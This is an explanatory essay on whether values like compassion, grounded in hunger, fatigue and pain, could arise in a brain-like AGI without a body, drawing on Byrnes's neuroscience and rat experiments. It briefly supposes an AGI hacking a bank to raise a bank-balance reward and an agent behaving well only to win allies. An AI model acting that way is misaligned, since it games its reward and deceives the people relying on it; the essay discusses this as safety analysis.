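# Values grounded in bodily drives, and a brain-like AGI without a body

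## Bodily drives, learned values and a machine without a body

People learn what to care about partly through their bodies. Hunger makes food matter, and one bad burn can make a person wary of stoves for life. Some researchers in neuroscience and AI safety think that values that seem far removed from the body, such as compassion and aversion to suffering, also develop partly from such signals. If they are right, it is unclear how those values would develop, if at all, in an artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities), that learned as the brain does but had no body.

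Suppose a man puts his palm on a hot pan and cries out. A woman beside him sees it, and a machine with a camera and a microphone records it. She winces, pulls her own hand in a little and turns on the cold tap almost before thinking about it. The machine may do well too, since a good one would recognise the pan, predict a blister and recommend cool water.

The woman has burned herself before, and nobody had to teach her that it was bad. When she hears the cry, her heart speeds up and her stomach tightens, and she can feel both. The cry may also act on her through circuits she was born with. In *Two subsystems* (2022), part of an online series on brain-like AGI, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists the sound of screaming among the cues that evolution had good reason to tie to innate reactions. The machine has only a recording of the cry and some correct predictions about skin.

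The woman's own hand doesn't hurt when she winces at the man's burn. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes describes a sociopath who watches an acquaintance take a punch. He may briefly remember being hit, but the memory brings no pain, and he goes on with his day. Past pain and a working body therefore can't fully explain the woman's wince. Something must also connect the man's state to her own sense of good and bad. Byrnes thinks a specific innate circuit does this. Beren Millidge, another researcher who links neuroscience to AI safety, argued in 2023 that the connection arises by default, because a brain that has learned to rate its own burns as bad will tend to rate other people's burns the same way.

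Cognitive empathy is knowing what someone else is feeling, and the machine in the kitchen might have plenty of it. Affective empathy is being moved by what the other feels. Compassion is wanting the other's suffering to end, for their sake. Byrnes gives the example of a torturer who is very good at understanding how her victim feels but has neither affective empathy nor compassion. A reader who commented on his post gave a milder example, in which a player who turns a losing game around at the last minute may picture the opponent's dismay quite accurately and chuckle.

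### Drives, rewards and learned values

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that computes this number from the learner's situation. In a game-playing program, the designers write this rule. Byrnes argues that the brain also has a reward function, produced by evolution. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he describes it as a list which says that pain is bad, that eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other things. Each entry is an innate drive, or primary reward.

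The same slice of bread is worth a lot before lunch and little after it, so a reward function that rewards eating when hungry needs information about the inside of the body as well as the bread. Interoception is the sensing of one's own bodily state, such as an empty stomach or a racing heart. Homeostasis is the process of keeping internal variables near a target value, called the set point. A person whose temperature drops below the set point shivers by reflex and also starts to want a coat, and this desire changes what the person does and learns.

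Valence is how good or bad a state or thought is for the learner at that moment. In Byrnes's account, the brain keeps and acts on thoughts with positive valence and replaces those with negative valence. Concepts also acquire valence. In *Valence & Normativity*, he observes that for someone who "likes" communism, any thought involving communism tends to have positive valence. He treats such likings as learned rules of thumb that innate drives help to set and adjust.

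A learned value is something a learner comes to care about through experience. Byrnes's example is the wish to get out of debt. No baby is born with a drive about debt. The wish comes from innate drives interacting with years of learning about money, shame, landlords and so on, and it would be hard to trace back to any single drive. Compassion is hard to trace in the same way, which is why people can disagree about how much of it comes from the body.

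A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that uses the same kinds of learning algorithms as the brain, including ones that learn from reward. It would need a reward function, which its designers could define however they liked.

### A learner and a set of fixed instincts

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He claims these parts learn from scratch, meaning their outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds innate, species-specific rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, and runs some behaviour entirely by itself. For example, mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that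 detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run.

The Steering Subsystem also sends reward to the Learning Subsystem, and this is the function that matters for values. In Byrnes's simplified illustration, human and squirrel cortex may run roughly similar algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards social standing, so the two animals end up wanting different things. On this view, every motivation, from the desire for food to the desire to understand the universe, ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem.

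The hypothalamus contains no concept of debt or of a colleague. Those concepts form in the cortex, in neurons that differ from person to person and carry no labels, so the genome cannot specify a connection to them in advance. Explaining how fixed innate circuits can respond to learned concepts is a version of the symbol grounding problem.

Byrnes's answer is a large set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. A researcher writing in Asterisk explains them using laughter. When someone tickles a baby, an innate circuit detects a mild sign of danger in an otherwise safe situation, and the baby laughs. Meanwhile, a Thought Assessor in the Learning Subsystem learns to predict that response. It starts with inputs from many neurons, keeps the ones that improve its predictions and weakens the rest. Over the years it comes to respond to more abstract mixtures of safety and threat,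 and the adult laughs nervously at an awkward remark over dinner. In the same way, the concept of a burn could come to carry some of the badness of an actual burn. Whether this would extend to somebody else's burn is a separate question.

All this is one researcher's hypothesis, and the Asterisk essay, though sympathetic, calls it "far from validated in its details". The essay cites some supporting evidence. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect most of the species-specific machinery to be. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation aversive. These findings fit the idea of a complicated innate teacher, but they do not test Byrnes's proposal about how the teacher's signals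 attach to concepts.

Neuroscientists dispute the other half of the picture, the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes argues for it in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022). Some of the evidence comes from newborns. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. Such evidence can easily mislead, as Byrnes admits. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. Byrnes also argues that a genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify the exact wiring of the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells. But his confidence comes most from having assumed the hypothesis for years and repeatedly found good explanations with it, which is some evidence, though weaker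 for a reader than for him.

Most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, take the opposing view that evolution equipped the mind with specialised innate modules. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network, which would make the cortex useful from the start. The dispute matters for values because, if the cortex learns from scratch, an engineer could copy its learning algorithm without copying any human motives. If the cortex comes with evolved social content, the copy would either lack something that human intelligence relies on or include some of that content, and the learner would be harder to separate from its drives than Byrnes supposes.

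### Three kinds of ingredient

Byrnes sorts everything that a Steering Subsystem could contain into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Present in humans? | Expected in an AGI by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | Curiosity; perhaps a pull of attention towards people and language | Yes | Yes |
| B: everything else in the human Steering Subsystem | Hunger, pain, disgust, awe, fear of spiders, social instincts | Usually, though some people lack parts of it | No |
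| C: anything else a programmer might invent | A drive to raise a bank balance or to predict stock prices | No | Yes |

Category A covers the drives that help a system start learning. A mature system that wanted to design a solar cell would not need inborn curiosity, because it would have learned that looking for new information helps. A system that knows nothing yet has not learned this, so its curiosity has to be built in. Curiosity alone might leave it studying the shapes of clouds forever, so Byrnes also suggests a pull towards human faces and speech, for which there is some evidence in newborns. His list is tentative, and he expects that he has missed things.

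Category B includes hunger and pain as well as the social instincts, which in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) he places upstream of compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness. His evidence that intelligence doesn't require social instincts is that some people have very unusual ones. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who understood science and language well and carried out elaborate plans. He also cites people with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who lacks an amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. The argument is reasonable for social instincts, although part of it rests on personal acquaintance. It is much weaker for hunger and pain, because nearly all of these people grew up getting hungry and hurt, so their intelligence is no evidence that a mind could develop without bodily drives.

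Byrnes expects category B to be missing mainly because of researchers' incentives. They get publications, jobs and money for capable systems, so he expects them to take the shortest route, which is to copy the Learning Subsystem and add category A. Nobody knows how the brain implements altruism, and building a clever system doesn't require finding out. Category C drives are easy to write. Someone who wants an AI to make money will put the bank balance in the reward function, which Byrnes thinks would work until the system became competent enough to borrow money or hack the bank's website.

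This is a forecast about how people will behave, and it could be wrong. Developers might decide to give an AGI something like pain or sympathy and work out how to do it, which Byrnes would welcome. He also expects large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, to fall short of general intelligence, and many AI researchers disagree with him. If those researchers are right, the Asterisk essay concedes, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

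Byrnes worries about a missing category B because a chain of ethical reasons has to end somewhere. Someone told that they ought to put pebbles in their ears will ask why, and "Because there aren't any in there" won't persuade them, because they see nothing wrong with empty ears. He thinks moral argument works on most people only because innate drives related to sympathy, fairness and loyalty eventually provide an answer to "why". An agent without any such drive could pass an ethics exam and might behave well to win allies, but it would have no other reason to behave well.

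### What it can mean to have no body

Here, a system is disembodied if it has no living body to keep within safe limits and receives no signals from one, even if it has cameras, microphones or text input. But a system can lack some features of a body without lacking them all.

A machine without a body may lack physiological needs. A data centre's temperature must stay within range, but cooling equipment takes care of that, and the learning system running on the chips neither gains nor loses anything as the temperature changes. The machine may also lack interoception, meaning signals about its own internal state. A warehouse robot can run out of battery, so it has something like a need, but if its learning algorithm never receives the charge level, it cannot learn from running low. Touch is separate from both, since a robot hand can have pressure sensors and no needs. A machine with all of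 these might still lack a childhood among people, with years of depending on others who could comfort or neglect it.

When people argue that intelligence requires a body, Byrnes answers with the example of Christopher Nolan, a celebrated author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. This is a good answer about intelligence but no guide to values, because Nolan could not move his limbs but still had a living body with needs of its own, and he grew up among people. Children raised in the worst Romanian orphanages had working bodies but almost nobody to care for them. An AGI in a data centre could lack both a living body and people to care for it.

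If an AGI resembled humans in every respect, one could expect it to behave as people do. Byrnes doubts that any future AGI will spend its early life in a human body, surrounded by people, so he thinks arguments about its safety require an understanding of how innate drives and life experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and of what happens when either is different. He describes that understanding as a textbook that nobody has written yet. Byrnes is discussing AGIs deliberately built with human social instincts, and human behaviour is an even weaker guide to an AGI without them.

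The gap also undermines the opposite inference, that compassion requires the capacity to feel pain. Human compassion develops in creatures who feel pain, but this does not show that pain is necessary for it, just as the flight of birds does not show that flying takes feathers. Firmer claims about a disembodied AGI would require knowing which human values depend on which bodily drives, how strongly, and what could replace those drives in a machine. Possible replacements include a simulated body, an artificial need, or a concern for others that its designers write directly into the reward function.

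## How hunger and fatigue teach values

Hunger is a good drive to start with because researchers have a formula for how it could produce reward and can change a rat's appetite with an injection. Suppose a student moves to a new city and walks home past a bakery. For the first week, its lit window means little to her. One evening, having skipped lunch, she goes in, and the bread makes her feel much better. A month later she is pleased to see the light on, and she would be sorry if the bakery closed.

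Her energy reserves had fallen that first evening, which made her uncomfortable and interested in food. Eating eased the discomfort, and her brain treated the relief as reward. The learned predictors that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors then came to anticipate relief from the taste of the bread, then from its smell, and then from the window and the street. Once the window had some positive valence of its own, she could want to walk that way without thinking about bread.

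In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sketches an innate rule. When an animal is undernourished, it feels hungry, its cortex starts to receive reward for getting food, and its fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain all go down.

### A formula for relief

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes reward as given, so it can explain how the student learns the way to the bakery but not why bread is rewarding. Older theories of homeostasis have the opposite gap. They explain why an animal corrects a deficit, but not how it learns to find food in a strange city. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, join the two by defining reward as movement towards the set point. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, write the rule like this:

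r = β(D now − D next)

D is the drive, the distance between the body's internal state and its set point. β is a positive constant that scales the reward. The reward is positive when an action brings the body closer to the set point, which lowers D, and negative when the body drifts further away.

In one of Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent has an energy level s with a set point of 0. Its drive is the square of the distance from the set point, D = s², and its reward is the fall in drive multiplied by β = 100. A meal adds 0.1 to s. If the agent is very hungry, at s = −0.5, a meal lowers its drive from 0.25 to 0.16 and earns a reward of 9. If it is only slightly hungry, at s = −0.1, the same meal lowers its drive from 0.01 to 0 and earns 1. Five meals in a row starting from −0.5 earn 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and a sixth overshoots the set point and gives a reward of −1. The agent also uses up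 0.003 of energy at every time step, so each step without food brings a penalty of about 0.3 at s = −0.5 and about 0.06 at s = −0.1.

The numbers work roughly like appetite. Food tastes better when a person is hungry, water tastes better when they are thirsty, and warmth is more pleasant when they are cold. The review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* calls this effect alliesthesia.

The rewards from the five meals add up to 25, which is the total fall in the drive multiplied by β. Because this total depends only on where the drive starts and ends, an agent that weighted present and future rewards equally would be indifferent between staying well fed and starving for a week before a feast. The feast would restore all the reward lost by starving. Keramati and Gutkin show that the indifference goes away if future rewards count for a little less than present ones, as they do for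 animals. For example, if a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its size, an agent that loses 9 now and regains 9 at the next step is 0.9 worse off. They prove that, with any such discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set point over time.

If the internal variable never changes, D now always equals D next and the reward is always zero, whether the variable is stuck at s = −0.5 or at 0. So the formula teaches nothing to a learner that has neither a varying body nor a variable that stands in for one. The variable also has to respond to what the learner does. The temperature in a data centre goes up and down, but if the cooling system corrects it regardless of the learner's actions, no action earns more reward than any other. Designers could still reward such a machine for other things, but this formula would not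 give it anything like the student's fondness for the bakery.

### From the meal to the value

The shape of the drive also affects what the agent prefers. At s = −0.5, a guaranteed meal earns 9. A coin toss between no meal and a double meal earns either 0 or 16, averaging 8, so the agent does better with the guaranteed meal. When Keramati and Gutkin let a simulated agent choose between two places that offered the same average amount of food, it came to prefer the one with the steady supply. Many people similarly dislike gambling with necessities, which may be one reason they value thrift and security.

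Bodily needs can also teach an animal to act before a deficit arrives. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals got a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped clearly on the first day, but the drop had gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin expect animals to learn deliberate actions in the same way, such as pressing a lever for heat when a cue predicts cold. People do something similar over a longer period when they stock up on food for the winter.

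The reward isn't quite the same as the relief, though. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reanalyse, thirsty birds had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one. For some birds, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and they soon pecked it. For others, it sent the same amount of water straight to the stomach through a tube, and they never took to it. Yet when birds got water by both routes, they stopped pecking after the same total amount, however much had gone through the tube. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that satisfaction depends on the water that reaches the body, while reward depends on an estimate, based mainly on taste, of how much good the water will do. They argue that saccharin is appealing because its sweet taste makes this estimate too high. A learned value can therefore depend on a signal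 that doesn't accurately track the body's need.

Hunger also makes a person care less about other things. Hungry animals lose interest in sex, and Keramati and Gutkin remark that people don't play chess on an empty stomach. The squared drive in the worked example doesn't capture this effect, because each need adds to it independently. Their general version of D has two adjustable exponents, and with suitable values a large deficit in one need reduces the reward for meeting any other.

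People in very different places feel obliged to feed a guest and are horrified when someone starves. Their own hunger probably has something to do with this, since a creature that had never needed food would have little reason to share food in particular. But the formula contains only the learner's own energy level. From that alone, the student would learn to value the baker as a source of bread, and would care whether he had eaten only if it affected the supply. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents learned to share food only when a partner's deficit counted in their own reward. Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys suggested that even an infant's love for the person who feeds it may not come from the feeding.

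### Fatigue as the cost of going on

Hunger has an obvious variable behind it, but researchers disagree about what the variable is for fatigue, or whether there is one. Sleepiness fits the formula fairly well, because the need for sleep builds up during the day and sleeping reduces it. Mental tiredness is harder to fit, because someone who can't face another spreadsheet after three hours of accounts may happily spend the evening on a difficult crossword.

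In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed an opportunity-cost theory of mental fatigue. People can use their attention and working memory for only a few things at a time, so working on one task keeps them from doing others. On this theory, the unpleasant feeling of effort signals what a person gives up by continuing. Suppose that at nine o'clock an hour on the accounts is worth 10 units to a bookkeeper and an hour on the best alternative is worth 6. She has good reason to carry on. By noon she has done the important entries and the rest are worth 5 an hour, while an overdue phone call has become worth 8. Carrying on now loses her 3 units an hour, and the work feels tiring. She hasn't run out of any mental resource, which would explain why an interesting problem or a large bonus can make the tiredness lift.

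Niv (2007), in *Cost Benefit Tonic Phasic*, uses a related calculation to explain how hard animals work. She argues that hunger and other motives change an animal's working speed through its overall rate of reward, which she ties to the background level of dopamine in the brain. When rewards are coming in quickly, the animal misses more reward with each idle second. Niv is explaining the vigour of a rat's responses rather than tiredness, but in both cases the animal needs a running estimate of how much reward it could get in a given time.

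The best-known rival is the idea that self-control uses up a limited store, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested it together on more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. A newer rival attributes fatigue to a substance that builds up in the brain. In 2022, Antonius Wiehler and colleagues compared people who had spent a day on demanding mental tasks with people who had done easier versions. The first group had more glutamate, a signalling chemical that is harmful in excess, in a part of the prefrontal cortex. They suggest that fatigue pushes people to stop so that the brain can clear the excess. The study was small and can't show that the glutamate caused the tiredness. This account and the one it rivals could both be partly right, since the drawbacks of continuing might include having more glutamate to clear.

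Whether fatigue makes sense for a machine without a body depends on what it tracks. If it tracks a by-product that rest removes, it is a homeostatic signal like hunger, and a machine that produces no such by-product would not have it. If it tracks opportunity cost, it would be useful to any system with limited computing power and more than one thing to do. Fatigue may therefore be the drive that depends least on having a body. Even so, a machine would learn something slightly different from the signal than people do, because it could remove the opportunity cost by switching to a better task and would have no reason to rest.

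For people, rest gains its value through relief, much as the bread did. Leisure also fits the opportunity-cost account, because an hour off is worth whatever a person could do with it. Fatigue may also teach people that there are limits to what they may ask of others. Many societies have a weekly day of rest, some have laws on working hours, and a decent ward manager thinks twice before asking a nurse to take a third night shift in a row. These norms plausibly come partly from people having been exhausted themselves. But research on fatigue measures effort and performance, so its link to these norms is an inference. Like the wince at someone else's burn, the moral step needs a further connection, because "being exhausted is bad for me" doesn't by itself lead to "I shouldn't exhaust her".

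### Does the value outlive the drive?

Suppose the student took a pill that ended her hunger for good, and kept her nourished. Would she go on liking the bakery?

The simplest learning rule predicts that she would stop. In reward-prediction learning, the learner stores a value V for the shop, which is its forecast of the reward there, and corrects the forecast after every visit:

new V = V + α(r − V)

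Here r is the reward that actually arrived and α is the learning rate, the share of the error that each visit corrects. If the reward falls to zero and α is 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining value. A value of 9 roughly halves in seven visits, to about 4.3, and is below 1 after 21. Psychologists call this fading extinction. For example, the birds gradually stopped pecking the green key once it gave no water.

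Gordon Allport, an American personality psychologist, thought that adult motives often don't work like this. In a 1937 paper he argued that a motive can become independent of the need that started it, which he called functional autonomy. A man may go to sea because he needs the wages, and years later, when he has money and a house inland, he longs to be back on a ship. A craftsman may go on doing careful work when nobody checks it any more and his income no longer depends on it.

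Both can be right about some cases, because extinction happens only when the learner meets the thing again and finds the reward missing. A person who burned a hand on a stove keeps away from hot stoves, so the fear is never tested. Keramati and Gutkin's simulations show something similar. An agent that started 30 units from its set point, with no prior knowledge, never went more than 40 units away in a million trials. Every step outwards brought a penalty, so it turned back and learned to avoid a region it had never visited.

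Another possibility is that a different reward replaced the original one. The sailor went to sea for wages, but he also gained friends, skill and the respect of a crew. If those are what he misses, his love of the sea was rewarded all along, and simple learning theory can explain it. This explanation is probably correct for many of Allport's examples.

Long practice can also make behaviour less sensitive to its results. Byrnes suggests in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* that if someone walks to the shelf for sweets often enough, the walk itself may acquire positive valence, and they may set off without having the sweets in mind. He cites a 1982 study by Christopher Adams in which heavily trained rats kept responding for an outcome that had lost its value. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson and colleagues, reports that the amount of training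 also changes how strongly rats react to eating the food when they are not hungry. These habits are the closest laboratory evidence comes to functional autonomy, but a habit of pressing a lever is still far from a craftsman's pride in his work.

The more important weakness of the human examples here is that they can't show what a value does without the drive behind it, because none of these people ever lost the drive. A woman who went hungry as a child may be unable to throw away stale bread at seventy, but this doesn't show that her value has survived the hunger that caused it, since she still gets hungry every day. So do the sailor and the craftsman.

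### Rats whose needs suddenly changed

An experimenter can't remove a rat's need for water, but can satisfy it for a day and see whether what the rat learned when thirsty still governs its behaviour. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and others ran a series of such experiments. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) used two batches of 16 rats. For six days they alternately deprived the rats of water for 22.5 hours and let them drink freely. Half of the rats first drank a flavoured solution on days when they were thirsty, and half on days when they weren't. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that solution. Finally, the experimenters let half of them drink their fill and tested every rat for half an hour with a lever that no longer delivered anything, so the rats couldn't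 learn anything new about the drink during the test.

| First drank the solution when | State during the test | Lever presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Among the rats that weren't thirsty, only those that had already drunk the solution in that state lost interest in the lever. The others pressed as hard as ever for a drink they didn't need. Lopez and colleagues conclude that the rats had to learn by direct experience what the drink was worth when they weren't thirsty, a process they call incentive learning. The groups had only eight rats each. The low figure in the first row was statistically reliable, but the apparent difference between 107 per cent and the two thirsty groups was not. In a second experiment, with 36 rats, a lever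 and a chain produced different drinks, and the rats cut back mainly on the action that had earned the drink they had tried when they weren't thirsty.

Balleine had found the same pattern with hunger and food pellets, and Dickinson and Dawson had found it when rats went from hungry to thirsty. Their rats had learned one action to get sugar water and another to get dry pellets. When tested thirsty, the rats favoured the action for sugar water only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

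A value can outlive the need that created it, but only briefly. When Lopez and colleagues let the rats earn drinks again, those that weren't thirsty pressed less, relative to their training level, than the thirsty ones, regardless of their earlier experience.

Salt gives a very different result. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) ran a tube into the mouths of 12 rats. Whenever a particular metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, the tube delivered a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. The rats hated the solution but could not avoid it. They turned away whenever the lever appeared and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 of these pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate severe sodium deficiency, a state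 they had never been in.

The next day the lever came out again, without any salt. The rats went to it on its first appearance that day, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. A lever that signalled sugar was no more attractive than before, and a third lever that signalled nothing still got almost no attention. The rats had only ever found strong salt disgusting. When their sodium levels had recovered five days later, the lever had lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since.

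A stored forecast alone can't make an animal want a lever it has had only bad experiences with. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, propose that the brain combines the stored value with the body's present state each time the cue appears. For cases where disgust turns into desire, their model adds log κ to the learned reward, where κ is a number that represents the bodily state. If the state hasn't changed since learning, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −1.3 and a shortage of salt raises κ to 5, the sum is about +0.3. The stored value stays the same, so the dislike can return once the body has enough salt. In their recordings, neurons in the ventral pallidum, a part of the brain's reward circuitry, normally fired strongly for a tone that signalled sugar but not for one that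 signalled intense salt. In salt-deprived rats, they fired at least as strongly for the salt tone as for the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted any salt while deprived.

The brain mechanism behind salt appetite is less settled than the behaviour. Robinson and Berridge attribute the appetite to circuits that rely on dopamine. But in another rat study, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of those circuits, had no effect on salt appetite.

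Rats in one experiment acted as though they knew how valuable salt is to a salt-deprived animal, but rats in the other did not know how valuable sugar water is to a thirsty one. Byrnes attributes the difference to timing. He thinks the body's state can change an animal's wants by two routes. In the first, a predictor learns that a drink is good when the animal is thirsty, but only after the animal has tasted it in that state. In the second, the predictor only forecasts that salt is about to arrive, and innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem evaluate that forecast according to the body's state. The second route needs no practice, but Byrnes thinks it works mainly for things that are about to happen. The salt came the instant the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap to get their drink.

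A detail from Balleine's hunger study supports him. Rats that had been trained while hungry and were now full pressed the lever eagerly but seldom opened the flap where the food would have been. Byrnes also retells Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily, where Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off cheerfully to buy more watermelon, and felt no nausea until he could see the stalls. When he put some in his mouth, he gagged.

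Byrnes isn't certain of his reading of the salt experiment. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt at times and had eaten feed containing some salt, so their learned predictors might have generalised from that. Similarly, thirsty rats need no special experience if the sugar water is weak enough, perhaps because it tastes like the ordinary water they have always drunk when thirsty.

### A body for training, or for good?

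If rats are any guide, the body supplies the reward from which an animal learns what is worth wanting, and for some of those wants it also continues to affect how strongly the animal feels them from moment to moment. A designer who trained a brain-like AGI with a real or simulated body and then removed the body would have to consider both effects.

Byrnes's argument about curiosity suggests that some drives could be temporary. Designers could probably switch curiosity off in a mature system, because exploration would still be useful to it. This reasoning is hard to extend to hunger. A machine that no longer needs energy gains nothing from liking bakeries, and it may gain nothing from caring that a stranger hasn't eaten, unless caring wins it allies.

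If the machine kept learning, values of this kind would be subject to extinction. They could weaken a little each time it met a hungry person and its own reward didn't change. How fast this would happen is unclear, because the rule with a learning rate of 0.1 is a simplified model, and real learners have habits, other rewards and situations that they never meet again. The designers could prevent the fading by stopping all learning when training ended, but the system then couldn't learn anything new and would lose much of what makes a brain-like learner useful.

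Even an agent that had stopped learning would react to the state of its body, or to whatever signal replaced it. In Yoshida and Man's grid simulation the set point is 0, so if an engineer disconnected a similar agent's simulated body and the input returned 0, the agent would permanently register perfect satiety. The salt-deprived rats suggest that wants tied closely to a bodily state could then collapse at once, without any unlearning.

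Concern for other people's hunger doesn't seem to depend so directly on one's own hunger, since people donate to famine relief after a large dinner. That makes it look more like the lever than the salt cue, because the learner can act on the value when the need itself is absent. This is the best reason to think that a body during training might be enough. But the donor was hungry before dinner and will be hungry again by morning, so she keeps relearning from her own body that going without food is bad. For a machine that continues to learn, it is safer to assume that it would need a bodily variable throughout its working life, or some other reward that maintains the value.

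## How one's own pain could ground concern for others

A person's own hunger, fatigue or pain doesn't by itself give them a reason to mind when somebody else is hungry, tired or in pain. Byrnes has proposed a brain circuit that would connect a person's own feelings to concern for others, and the circuit depends on the body at several points.

Suppose Zoe, a cellist, shuts a car door on her left hand while her friend Ben stands next to her. Ben flinches and feels awful for her. That evening she texts him that she has broken two fingers and will miss Saturday's concert. He feels awful again, although he is alone, looking at his phone.

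### Why a text message is hard to explain

Ben's hypothalamus and brainstem can respond to a fixed set of signals, such as pain, body temperature and physiological arousal (the alertness that goes with a racing heart). But Ben understands Zoe's message through learned, unlabelled concepts of Zoe, cellos and Saturday. This is the symbol grounding problem again, now for somebody else's feelings. Something has to connect the learned concepts, which are the symbols, to signals that an innate circuit can use.

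In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes considers two quick answers and finds both incomplete. The first is that the genome wires the right neurons to the right circuit. Brain regions specialise, so the genome might distinguish a pattern about sound from one about sight, but that is too coarse to help. Hearing that Xiu thinks you are cute and hearing that Fang does are the same kind of sensory event, yet you may feel very differently about them. The second answer is that Ben's brain learns the connection. But learning needs a teaching signal, and there is no obvious source of one that marks the moments when Zoe is in pain.

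Millidge's theory of empathy by default would not need such a signal. A brain can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it has to estimate the rest, and its low estimate for "my fingers are crushed" would carry over to "Zoe's fingers are crushed."

Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the spillover from Ben's own pain to other people's would fade, and he doubts that it would last even five minutes. A child who likes tofu might at first be drawn to feta because the two look similar, but after one bite the child would judge feta by its taste. In the same way, Ben's brain would soon learn that crushed fingers hurt only when they are his own.

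A commenter objected that small children depend on the people around them, so their early experience might reward them for other people's wellbeing. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood rules once the reasons for them go away. For example, driving was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but he started driving without hesitation when he was old enough. This is a good reply to the idea that early dependence makes people permanently kind, but it assumes that dependence on others ends with childhood, and for most people it doesn't.

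### Byrnes's circuit, part by part

Byrnes can use the overlap Millidge describes between one's own pain and someone else's, as long as something stops the brain from unlearning it. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes a mechanism that would do this, and he says he becomes less confident as he goes along.

It starts with innate detectors for other people, which are simple circuits in Ben's brainstem that respond to faces, voices and a human way of walking. Any of them can switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). He is very confident about the detectors, because almost all animals treat their own kind differently from everything else, for example when they mate, fight or look after their young. He guesses that the flag is somewhere in the hypothalamus.

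He is just as confident about the learned predictors, the Thought Assessors. One learns which thoughts usually accompany the flag, so the flag can come on when Ben merely reads Zoe's name. Others learn from Ben's own states, with one predicting his pain, one his arousal, and one whether he is feeling pleasure or displeasure.

A predictor that updates at the wrong moment will learn the wrong associations. Byrnes imagines that he is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. If his brain linked its alarm to whatever he was thinking about, he would become nervous about Taylor Swift. He suggests that the brainstem pulls his attention from the daydream to the spider, and that the predictor learns only while he is attending to what he sees.

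For feelings, he proposes that the brainstem instead briefly withdraws Ben's attention from his own body when the flag comes on. Ben's cortex still contains models of bodily feelings, such as what a throbbing hand is like, but for a fraction of a second the state of his own hand no longer determines which of them are active. His other thoughts, which are about Zoe, activate the throbbing-hand model, and the predictor that learned from Ben's own pain responds to it. Because the flag is on at the same time, the innate circuits can treat the response as information about someone else's pain.

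This predictor learns only while Ben is attending to his own body. His hand isn't hurting, which would normally count as an error and weaken the prediction, but learning is switched off at that moment, so the tofu argument doesn't apply.

Byrnes thinks that Ben must have at least two predictors for a signal such as arousal. One uses what Ben sees, so if he and Zoe often quarrelled, it would make him tense whenever he saw her. The other uses only his models of bodily feeling, so it would respond if Zoe seemed tense. With both, his innate circuits can distinguish how he feels about Zoe from how Zoe seems to feel. Byrnes felt "pretty good" about this part and about the role of attention, though he had been working on them for only a year or two.

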